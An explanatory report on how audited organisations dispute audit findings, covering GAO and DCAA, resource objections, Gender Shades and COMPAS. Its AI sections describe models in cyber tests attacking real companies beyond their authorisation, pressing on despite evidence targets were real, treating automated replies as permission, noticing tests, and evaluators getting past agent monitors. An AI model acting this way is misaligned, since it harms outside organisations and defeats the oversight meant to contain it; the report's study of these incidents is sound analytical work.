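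But if the auditors had tested too little to call a billing system inadequate, they had also tested too little to call it adequate, and the supervisors could have ordered more tests. In one audit, the supervisor instead asked a second auditor to write a clean report in a day, and the second auditor did so without reading the working papers. POGO's *DCAA Responds to GAO Report on Auditing Controversy* makes the same objection to a 19-page reply by the director of DCAA's Western Region, who had said that the original findings had to change because they lacked supporting documents. DCAA also said it had no evidence that supervisors "willfully" removed findings. Even if that is true, it concerns only the supervisors' motives, and the final opinions would still be unsupported.

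DCAA had a fair complaint about how it was allowed to reply. GAO ran the case as an investigation and refused to show DCAA the draft, so DCAA had to answer from briefings. GAO summarised DCAA's position and printed two of its letters, but left out the regional director's detailed memorandum that came with one of them. According to POGO, a DCAA auditor complained about the omission to a senator three days after the report's date.

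GAO and DCAA also disagreed over whether managers had created an abusive environment. The regional director replied that management knew of no "factual data" to support this charge. GAO had withheld names and incidents because several witnesses feared retaliation. This was a good reason to withhold them, but without them DCAA could not rebut the charge in detail and readers had to trust GAO.

DCAA conceded a good deal in practice. It withdrew two reports that the inspector general had told it to withdraw more than a year earlier, and it stopped letting supervisors sign reports on contractors' internal controls without a more senior manager's involvement. New audits replaced favourable opinions with unfavourable ones in three cases and, according to DCAA, confirmed a favourable opinion in a fourth.

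These new audits are an imperfect guide to what the original audits would have concluded if the supervisor had not dropped findings. In one of the three, the new auditors found that the contractor had broken the rules on a ground that was not in the 2005 working papers. The clean opinion was therefore wrong, but this does not confirm the dropped findings.

DCAA argued that the 13 cases were a very small part of the more than 2,800 assignments that the three offices completed in three years. GAO stood by its conclusions on all 13. GAO's *DCAA Audits: Widespread Problems with Audit Quality Require Significant Reform* (2009) later examined DCAA offices nationwide.

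### How Meta and Anthropic explained their test incidents

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The developers were explaining their own incidents, mostly before any outside reviewer had reported, but they could choose from the same causes as an audited agency.

Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an independent company that tests models for Meta (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The error had given the model access to the internet.

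Irregular seems to accept much of this. ComplexDiscovery reports that an Irregular spokesperson traced Meta's incident to the same problem in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also admits that, through human error, a fictional company's name in one evaluation matched a real web domain. The Record noted that the post contained no new information and did not give the total number of incidents.

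Meta's explanation covers how its model got online but not why the model then attacked another company. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model also changed that company's internal systems. Irregular's mistake alone can't explain those changes.

*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, as saying she was taken aback that the developers had not been monitoring their models in real time. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts.

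Anthropic has published much more, and its explanation has changed. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three incidents in tests run with Irregular. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is a fault in how the model behaves. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone, and not Irregular, were responsible.

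A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. These were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the test had contributed by giving the models false information.

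In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic withdrew the claim in its July account that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements. Government auditors treat managers' testimony with the same caution. When Anthropic tested a new monitoring system on the worst of the incidents, the monitor also relied on the model's reasoning and wrongly concluded that nothing real was at stake.

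### Telling a faulty test from a faulty model

Records of the test environment should show how a model got online. If the network settings show that a connection was open before the run began, whoever set up the test made that mistake. If the connection was closed and the model broke out, the environment may still have had a flaw, but the model's conduct needs much more explanation. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) makes this distinction between the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic and the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI agent exploited an unknown vulnerability to reach the internet.

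To find out why its models went on to attack, Anthropic restarted them from chosen points in the original incidents, changed the evidence they saw, and checked whether they behaved differently. If a model attacked only because the test had misled it, better information should stop the attack.

The three models responded differently:

| Model | What it did in the incident | What happened in the reruns |
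|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Attacked significantly less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept insisting that it was in a simulation | Clearer signs of a real target made no meaningful difference; it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real | Continued the attack in most reruns |

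For Opus 4.7, the results suggest that clearer instructions would have prevented much of the harm, so the test was a large part of the cause. The Mythos 5 results point more towards the model as the cause. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier part of the run, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In July, Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as one ground for cautious optimism. The result for that model weakens this argument, because the model may have stopped by luck.

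Another approach is to put several models through the same faulty test. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three faced the same environment, so it can't explain the difference between them. The cause of the 30 per cent rate is less clear, because it could reflect a fault that the newer models share or a test that pushes almost any model towards harm. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world.

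Irregular may be able to make a better comparison from real runs. According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’ that led to Meta*, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all named Irregular's environment in their disclosures. If Irregular kept full logs, it could count how often each developer's models found an open connection and how often they did not use it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate exercise. Anthropic acknowledged that the model took unauthorised actions there too. The exercises differed, so their results aren't directly comparable, but this one shows that Mythos 5 could misbehave online even when nobody had connected it by mistake.

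The test environments were also at fault. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, and that is very likely correct. They also would not have happened if the models had stopped when they first had good evidence that a target was real.

The subtraction used for the benefits agency doesn't work here. The new form and the missing check each reduced the agency's accuracy, and the reductions added up to 20 points. But a break-in requires both an open connection and a reckless model, so it makes no sense to say that the connection caused 70 per cent of it. An auditor should report both causes and make a recommendation for each.

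A developer still has reasons to prefer blaming the test. Closing a connection is quicker than retraining a model, and customers will worry less about a product if the only problem was a contractor's settings. Anthropic argues that ordinary users are unlikely to see this behaviour, since they don't normally tell the model to conduct a cyberattack and the released versions have safeguards that were removed for the tests. But Anthropic moved away from blaming the test as its evidence improved, which makes its account more credible than Meta's short statement.

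Anthropic still designed the experiments and chose what to publish. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its original search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which METR will also investigate.

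## How do audited organisations argue that they lack the resources?

An organisation can agree with the auditor about a fault and its cause but still say that it lacks the resources for the remedy. Managers often complain of "limited resources" without saying which of four things they mean. They may be unable to do what the auditor asks at all, or unable to do it by the date the auditor wants. They may think the benefit is too small to justify the resources required. Or they may be unwilling to spare the staff or computing power that the audit itself needs.

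An organisation that objects to the remedy usually concedes the finding. A manager who says there is no money to restore a missing check, for example, has admitted that the check is missing. The main exception is an organisation that argues nobody could reasonably meet the standard, because it is disputing the criteria. An organisation that says it can't spare staff for the audit concedes nothing, since the auditor hasn't found anything yet and may never do so without those staff.

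### Testing the claim

The invented software company argued that it had only two testers to run its three-week tests. If one tester handles each release, its 12 releases a year need 36 weeks of testing. The two testers have roughly 90 working weeks between them, so they can test every release unless they spend most of their time on other work. But if five releases are ready on the same day in March, the fifth won't finish testing for nine weeks. The company's objection is therefore really about scheduling, and it could meet the recommendation by spacing out its releases.

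If the shortage is real, the auditor can ask whether the managers requested money for a third tester. If they never asked, the shortage is at least partly their choice. If they asked and the board refused, the auditor should look at what the board funded instead and perhaps address the recommendation to the board. US federal agencies leave some evidence on this point. Under a 2019 law, they must accompany their annual budget request with a list of recommendations that have gone unimplemented for a year or more, so a reader can compare the two. The Department of Health and Human Services' *FY 2025 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* lists 767 such recommendations. GAO's *Audit Recommendations* (2023) found that agencies varied in how much detail they gave, so the comparison isn't always informative.

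The auditor should also ask about an interim safeguard that needs fewer resources. The company could run a two-day version of the test, or send an untested release to 50 customers before the rest. A named executive should accept the remaining risk in writing, with an expiry date. This is useful because executives who readily approve a sentence about limited resources may hesitate to sign their names to a particular hazard. But it doesn't settle whether the executive is entitled to accept a risk that customers bear.

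An organisation needs figures to argue that a remedy costs more than it is worth. The benefits agency's missing check accounted for at most 5 wrong decisions in every 100. If a second check costs $4 per claim, the agency would spend $400 per 100 claims to prevent those five errors, or $80 per error. That is worthwhile if a wrong decision costs $150 to correct later. If the check prevents only one error per 100 claims, preventing it costs $400, and the agency has a reasonable case for refusing unless the law requires the check.

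### Two federal audits from November 2026

In its undercover test of how agencies handle reports of inaccessible websites, GAO also looked more closely at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD officials told GAO that the department had "very likely" developed technology without testing whether disabled people could use it. According to FedScoop, HUD lost all its temporary and potentially permanent accessibility staff in 2025 and paused its planned next steps indefinitely. Officials wanted a central system to track testing, but only if they had the staff for it.

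GAO largely accepted this argument. It asked HUD to find "cost-effective ways to fulfill key roles", which could include sharing staff or training existing ones. But GAO still expected HUD to test, and asked it to verify the results. HUD also had no data on how much technology it was developing or buying, so it could hardly have shown how many testers it needed.

GAO was less accommodating in the other audit, published on 18 November, which examined 22 agencies' plans for "zero trust" security, in which a network keeps verifying every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is already inside. Seventeen agencies' plans fell short of the requirements. According to PJ Media's *Report Reveals That Most Government Agencies Were Not Compliant With Federal Cyber* (2026), GAO named staff shortages, insufficient funding and competing technology priorities as obstacles. GAO still issued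 40 recommendations to the 17 agencies. Thirteen agencies accepted them, and four neither agreed nor disagreed.

GAO seems right to have held firm, because many of the gaps were in paperwork and planning. Agencies had incomplete inventories of the users and devices on their networks and inadequate records of their sensitive systems. An agency that can't afford to rebuild its network can still list what is connected to it, and it needs that list to estimate the cost of rebuilding. Five agencies, including the Departments of Labor and Veterans Affairs, met the requirements, which shows that the task was possible, although those five may have had more money or simpler networks.

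HUD described its shortage during the audit and had no comments on the report, and GAO itself listed the obstacles to zero trust, so neither case was a formal rebuttal. GAO took the shortage into account in one of the remedies and kept asking for the other, but the agency's lack of money did not lead GAO to withdraw a finding in either case.

### How often do organisations blame resources?

Official counts of the reasons for inaction are scarce. The Queensland Audit Office's *2025 status of Auditor-General’s recommendations* (2025) comes close to providing one. The office asked 79 public bodies in the Australian state about 362 recommendations, and they reported that 203 (56 per cent) were still outstanding. Of these, 41 (a fifth) concerned strategic and operational planning, and the bodies blamed the lack of progress on a shortage of funding, competing priorities and other factors. The office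 didn't say how many of the 41 were outstanding because of funding.

Some councils said they lacked people who could do financial forecasting, or lost staff too often to keep the expertise. Money alone might not fix these shortages quickly. Twelve recommendations from 2016–17 were still outstanding after eight or nine years, a delay that is hard to explain by a need for more time.

For reports from 2021–22 to 2023–24, the bodies set deadlines for 168 recommendations. They had implemented 107 of these, 85 of them on time, a share the Queensland Audit Office gives as 79 per cent. That figure leaves out 36 recommendations that were overdue and still unfinished. Counting those as late reduces the on-time share to 85 of 143, or 59 per cent. The bodies had set these deadlines themselves, which is a reason to ask for milestones when one of them wants an extension.

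All of this comes from the organisations' own reports, which the office did not audit. A Queensland Parliament committee noticed an apparent decline in the implementation rate over the last few years and suggested in *Consideration of Auditor-General Report 3* that the reasons could be explored further.

### How much does an AI audit need?

AI developers more often resist outside auditors by citing trade secrets and privacy than by citing cost. Either way, the auditor has less to work with. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much this weakens an audit.

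The researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, to stand in for the auditor. They trained it on models where they already knew the right answer, tested it on cases it hadn't seen, and varied its access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's output alone to its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations that lead to the output. Data meant how many queries the auditor could put to the model, and compute meant the size of the probe. They ran the audit 64 times for each combination and recorded how well it did. They then drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good audits, like contour lines on a map. Where a curve slopes, the auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another.

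They tested the probe on three tasks: estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, detecting whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to some other input, and detecting lies by four large language models. They scored the first task by average error and the other two by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

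| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Swapped responses | Adds 0.08 for the raw score behind the prediction, 0.06 for the last hidden layer and 0.05 for the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
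| Lies | Adds 0.13 for the hidden layer nearest the output and 0.01 or less for each further layer | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts | Adds at most 0.035 for a probe 25 times larger |

These results give a developer some support. If an auditor wants to see a model's internals to measure unequal treatment, the developer can reasonably offer more queries instead. In the lie task, it can offer one hidden layer and, for most of the models, withhold the deeper ones. With that one layer, the probe scored 0.92 on 100 transcripts, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored on 3,000 transcripts without it. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98.

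The results for swapped responses support the auditor's case. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. The developer is the suspect here, so if it provides only predictions, the auditor has no chance of catching it. A general complaint that an audit is too burdensome is therefore hard to assess. The developer should say which resource is the burden and what it would provide instead, so that the auditor can work out whether the substitute would ruin the audit.

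Goyal and colleagues measured what auditors gain from each resource, but not what it costs developers to supply it. Their compute figure covers only the auditor's probe, which has at most 200,000 parameters, and excludes the machines that run the developer's model. Generating a few thousand short replies would add very little load for a company that serves the public, but tests in which a model works for hours cost far more. The first two tasks also used small classifiers with five inputs, which are far simpler than a commercial chatbot.

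The probe also scored well only on the kind of lie it had been trained on. With full access and the most data, it averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on new kinds. If a developer and an auditor negotiate an efficient test for one kind of deception, its results are weak evidence about other kinds.

Experience in other industries suggests that AI developers could support more extensive audits than they tend to offer. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits that look at how a system's parts work together, notes that IT auditors routinely get full access to material on a company's operations. It also cites the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit serves regulators in several countries. AI developers could similarly reduce the burden of audits by letting several evaluators share the same test runs.

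Developers have recently given outside evaluators substantial resources when they wanted to. OpenAI agreed to host six people from Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, for four months and to provide tools and compute, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic has given six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Companies of this size can clearly afford to host half a dozen people.

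### The evaluators' own limits

Evaluators are short of resources too. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The increase is real, but the two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from one funding initiative in October 2024. That is more than METR's total contributions for the year, so some of the money must belong to another year's accounts.

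Still, METR has much more money than it expected to have. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has since said the problem is finding talent. METR had about 35 employees at the time and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. It later grew somewhat but still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

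METR does not accept money from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free tokens to run their models. A developer that says it can't spare computing power can therefore shrink METR's tests even though it doesn't fund METR. Other evaluators depend on developers for money. Anthropic, for example, is paying for Accenture's embedded work, although it thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

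A developer can also dismiss a finding as weakly supported more easily when the evaluator is small. Suppose an evaluator has time for only 20 test runs, and the model does something harmful in two of them. The observed rate is 10 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 per cent. The developer can fairly say that the evaluator has not established how often the problem occurs. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that moving from a single model to several interacting agents introduces many more sources of variance, so evaluators need more runs, and each run is also more expensive.

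A developer that dismisses two failures in 20 runs as too little evidence must also dismiss 20 runs without a failure. A model that misbehaves 10 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. The developer could settle the matter by paying for another 2,000 runs. If it rejects the finding and refuses to pay for more runs, the evaluator should report both decisions.

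Some findings need very little data. METR's *Updates* describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar success. If an attack gets past a monitor and the developer can reproduce it, the size of the team that found it doesn't matter. But such a small team can't show that it found every vulnerability, so a developer shouldn't cite its report as evidence that the rest of the system is sound.

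The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was easier to criticise as thin. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved. They could report what the logs contained, but couldn't rerun the model to test why it had acted as it did. OpenAI could fairly call their explanation of the model's behaviour thin, though it could have given them access to the model.

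## How do audited organisations argue that the auditor examined the wrong thing?

An organisation can accept every number in an audit report and still say the auditor measured the wrong thing. These scope objections take six main forms. The hypothetical software company, which published 4 of its 12 releases without a safety test, could raise any of them.

| Objection | What the company might say | What would help to settle it |
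|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The board hired the auditor to check the accounts, and safety tests are a separate matter. | The contract or law that authorises the audit |
| Period | The audit covered the year of an office move, when everything slipped. | The same count for the years before and after |
| Sample | The auditor counted only head-office releases, and other offices are more careful. | A count, or a random sample, from the other offices |
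| Version tested | The company has since replaced its release software. | A repeat of the test on the new software |
| Test settings | The auditor got an untested release through by using an administrator's account, which managers don't have. | A repeat from a manager's account |
| Choice of standard | Injuries to customers matter, and the auditor counted missing tests. | A decision about what the audit is for |

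Most of these disputes end when somebody does more counting or repeats a test, except those over the auditor's mandate or the choice of standard. An organisation can get a true finding removed from a report on the grounds that the auditor had no right to make it. NOAA's chief lawyer sought this when he challenged GAO's authority to audit DOGE's access to computer systems. When the dispute is over standards, both sides may agree on all the evidence and still reach opposite conclusions.

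### Limits set before the work and objections made after it

Auditors and auditees often agree on limits to an audit's scope before the work starts, for instance at GAO's opening meeting. Neither side has seen the findings at that point, which makes it harder to choose limits to suit them, although a manager who already knows which office has the problem can still suggest that the auditor visit a different one. The auditor should publish the agreed limits and keep the conclusions within them.

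An objection first raised after a bad result deserves more suspicion. Readers can ask whether the organisation would have complained about the same test if the result had been good. If the software company advertised last year's clean audit, which also covered only the head office, it can't easily reject this year's audit for being too narrow. But late objections are sometimes correct, since people find some faults in a test only when they study the results.

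Outside researchers and journalists usually test a product without first agreeing on terms with the company. The company can't dispute the scope until it sees the results, so the timing of its objection is weak evidence of its motives. Two well-known audits of algorithms followed this pattern.

### Gender Shades and Amazon's reply

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They labelled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries by gender and skin type, ran them through the programs in 2017, and reported errors separately for the four resulting groups. Microsoft's program was wrong about 6.3 per cent of all the faces but 20.8 per cent of the faces of darker-skinned women.

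Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They used the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
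| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in 2018 had all improved a great deal, while the two newly audited companies had error rates close to the first three's original rates. This suggests that naming companies publicly leads them to improve, although the researchers did not pick the companies at random and some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

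Amazon disputed the scope on three grounds. It said the researchers had tested facial analysis, which predicts attributes such as gender, so their results showed nothing about facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity and which police were using. It also said they had not used the current version of its product, Rekognition, and had ignored the confidence threshold, a setting that discards results with confidence scores below a chosen level. Amazon recommended a threshold of 99 per cent for police work.

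Buolamwini answered that the paper had said plainly which function it tested, and that a serious weakness in one way of analysing faces is a reason to check the others. Amazon was right that an error rate for guessing gender is not an error rate for matching identities, and anyone who read the study as a measurement of police searches misread it. But the researchers had not claimed to measure police searches, so this part of Amazon's reply did not weaken their finding.

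The threshold argument has two weaknesses. Suppose a program labels 100 photographs of darker-skinned women and gets 31 wrong. With a strict threshold, it might label only 60 of them and get 3 wrong, an error rate of 5 per cent. The other 40 would get no label, and if the program labelled nearly every photograph of a lighter-skinned man, it would still work worse for the women. Amazon also couldn't make its customers use the setting. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a prominent police user of Rekognition, said in early 2019 that it did not set a threshold.

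Amazon later improved the function it had dismissed as irrelevant. *Saving Face* (2020) describes a further test, on photographs of celebrities, in which the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups in guessing gender was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai, another supplier. Microsoft and Amazon had both released updated versions after the audits. Their products still performed much worse for some groups than for others on other tasks, however, and *Saving Face* raises the possibility that companies fix only what an outsider has publicly tested.

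### ProPublica, Northpointe and two meanings of fairness

The 2016 dispute over COMPAS was about the standard used to judge it. COMPAS is a risk score, sold by a company then called Northpointe, that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black people.

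Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. It argued that with a fair score, people with the same rating should reoffend at about the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS did fairly well by that measure. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63 per cent of those who were black and 59 per cent of those who were white reoffended.

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gaps ProPublica found follow directly from applying a score that is fair in Northpointe's sense to two groups that reoffend at different rates. The 2017 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) sets this out in one equation:

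FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It has four terms:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who go on to reoffend. Northpointe wanted this to be equal across groups.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to rate high risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the score rates high risk anyway. This is the rate that ProPublica found to be unequal.

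In this example, a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 3,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50 per cent, so 1,500 people reoffend. The score rates 65 per cent of them, or 975, as high risk. Those 975 are 60 per cent of everyone it rates as high risk, so it gives that rating to 1,625 people, 650 of whom do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 650 out of the 1,500 people who do not reoffend, or about 43 per cent.

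In the second group the base rate is 30 per cent, so 900 people reoffend and 2,100 don't. The score rates 975 people high risk, of whom 585 reoffend and 390 don't. About 19 per cent of the people who don't reoffend are therefore rated high risk. A high rating carries the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but someone who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to receive one in the first group as in the second.

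No adjustment to the score can remove this disparity while the base rates differ and the PPV stays the same, unless it eliminates false positives. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 19 per cent, the score would have to miss about 72 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 35 per cent, and the groups' false negative rates would then be unequal.

The equation fits the real case closely. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* gives base rates of 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With these rates, the PPVs above and ProPublica's published false negative rates (28 and 48 per cent), the equation gives false positive rates of about 44 and 23 per cent. ProPublica and Northpointe had both described the same score correctly.

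Northpointe therefore had a good answer to the charge that its score was less reliable for black defendants, but it had not shown that the score did no unequal harm. Chouldechova also notes that when courts punish people rated high risk more severely, a score without predictive bias can still have a disparate impact, depending on how and where they use it. A judge who wants to know what "high risk" means will care about PPV, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. The base rates are also flawed because they count new charges rather than new crimes. If police charge black residents more readily for the same conduct, that error affects both sides' measures.

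An auditor who expects this argument should say which standard the audit uses and why, and also report results under the other standard if the data allow it, as ProPublica's did.

### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra

Scope disputes over AI models are often about test settings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly disables a developer's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous hacking requests and actions) to measure what the underlying model can and will do.

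The hacking exercise in which AISI gave Mythos 5 live internet access shows how much test settings can matter. AISI ran it 122 times across several models on 28 July 2026, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that neither model was commercially available in the configuration tested. According to OpenAI, the instructions named several systems as out of bounds but did not say how the agents could use the open internet, and AISI identified this as a possible contributing cause. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" to him, given the absence of network restrictions and classifiers.

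He may be right, but a predictable result can still be informative. Testing a model with the protections removed is a fair way to find out whether it will attack outsiders in some circumstances, though a poor way to estimate how often customers will see that happen.

AISI published a more controlled test on 28 September, this time of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. The model got a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated all the responses, so no real system was at risk. AISI wanted to see whether the model would attack software projects outside the exercise to succeed.

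Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off during these runs.

These figures suggest that, in this scenario, the new model was more inclined than its predecessors to go beyond its assignment. They don't show that the released product attacks outsiders in 29 per cent of sessions. As AISI pointed out, customers get the model with classifiers designed to block this behaviour. Few customers also give it an impossible hacking task with internet access. The result is still relevant to the product because, if the classifiers fail or a customer has permission to work without them, the main remaining safeguard is the model's own restraint.

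AISI's instructions had a large effect. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model on 3 September, includes an earlier set of AISI's results. Astra behaved in this way in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. The 12 per cent and the later 29.2 per cent may come from different versions of the test or different scoring methods, so they shouldn't be read as a trend.

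Given the fall from 60 to 2, OpenAI could reasonably argue that much of the problem lay in vague instructions. It could also point out that Astra often asked for permission before acting and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. But Help Net Security adds that Astra did this even in some cases where it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a subset of runs that AISI considered likely to produce violations, Astra mentioned the scope in its reasoning every time and still often went ahead, so it had not simply overlooked the question.

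OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the September figures. It would have had trouble objecting to the missing classifiers, because it says in the system card that it runs its own main safety evaluations without system-level safeguards, so that the model's underlying behaviour meets its standard. It does the same when testing resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

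AISI regards the simulation as the main limit on its results. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in them. If it attacked only when it had worked out that they were fake, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real settings. AISI said only that it was "possible" the model would attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

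OpenAI can't use that limit against AISI without weakening its own case. It says Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, against 73 for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of those tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags. That is a sensible check, but it can't catch a model that suspects a test without writing so. OpenAI's and AISI's results are also compatible, because a model can misbehave less in ordinary office coding and more when given a hacking problem it cannot solve.

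On the day AISI published, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The decision concerned a different model and followed OpenAI's own tests, so it wasn't a concession to AISI, but it makes it harder to argue that AISI was looking for a problem that doesn't matter.

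### "That was a pre-release version"

OpenAI did reply to a later AISI test, published on 1 December. AISI had built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI answered that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking and extra checks on customers who want wider access.

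This is a fair statement about customers' risk, but it doesn't address AISI's main claim, which was about what the model can do. Nothing in the reply suggests that the released model has less knowledge of how to break into networks than the one AISI tested.

AISI's own caveats limit the result more. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), nobody was defending the network, one of Windows's standard protections was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. OpenAI could hardly have objected to the router before the test, because the misconfiguration was accidental. Only a repeat test with the router fixed would show how much the fault contributed to the result.

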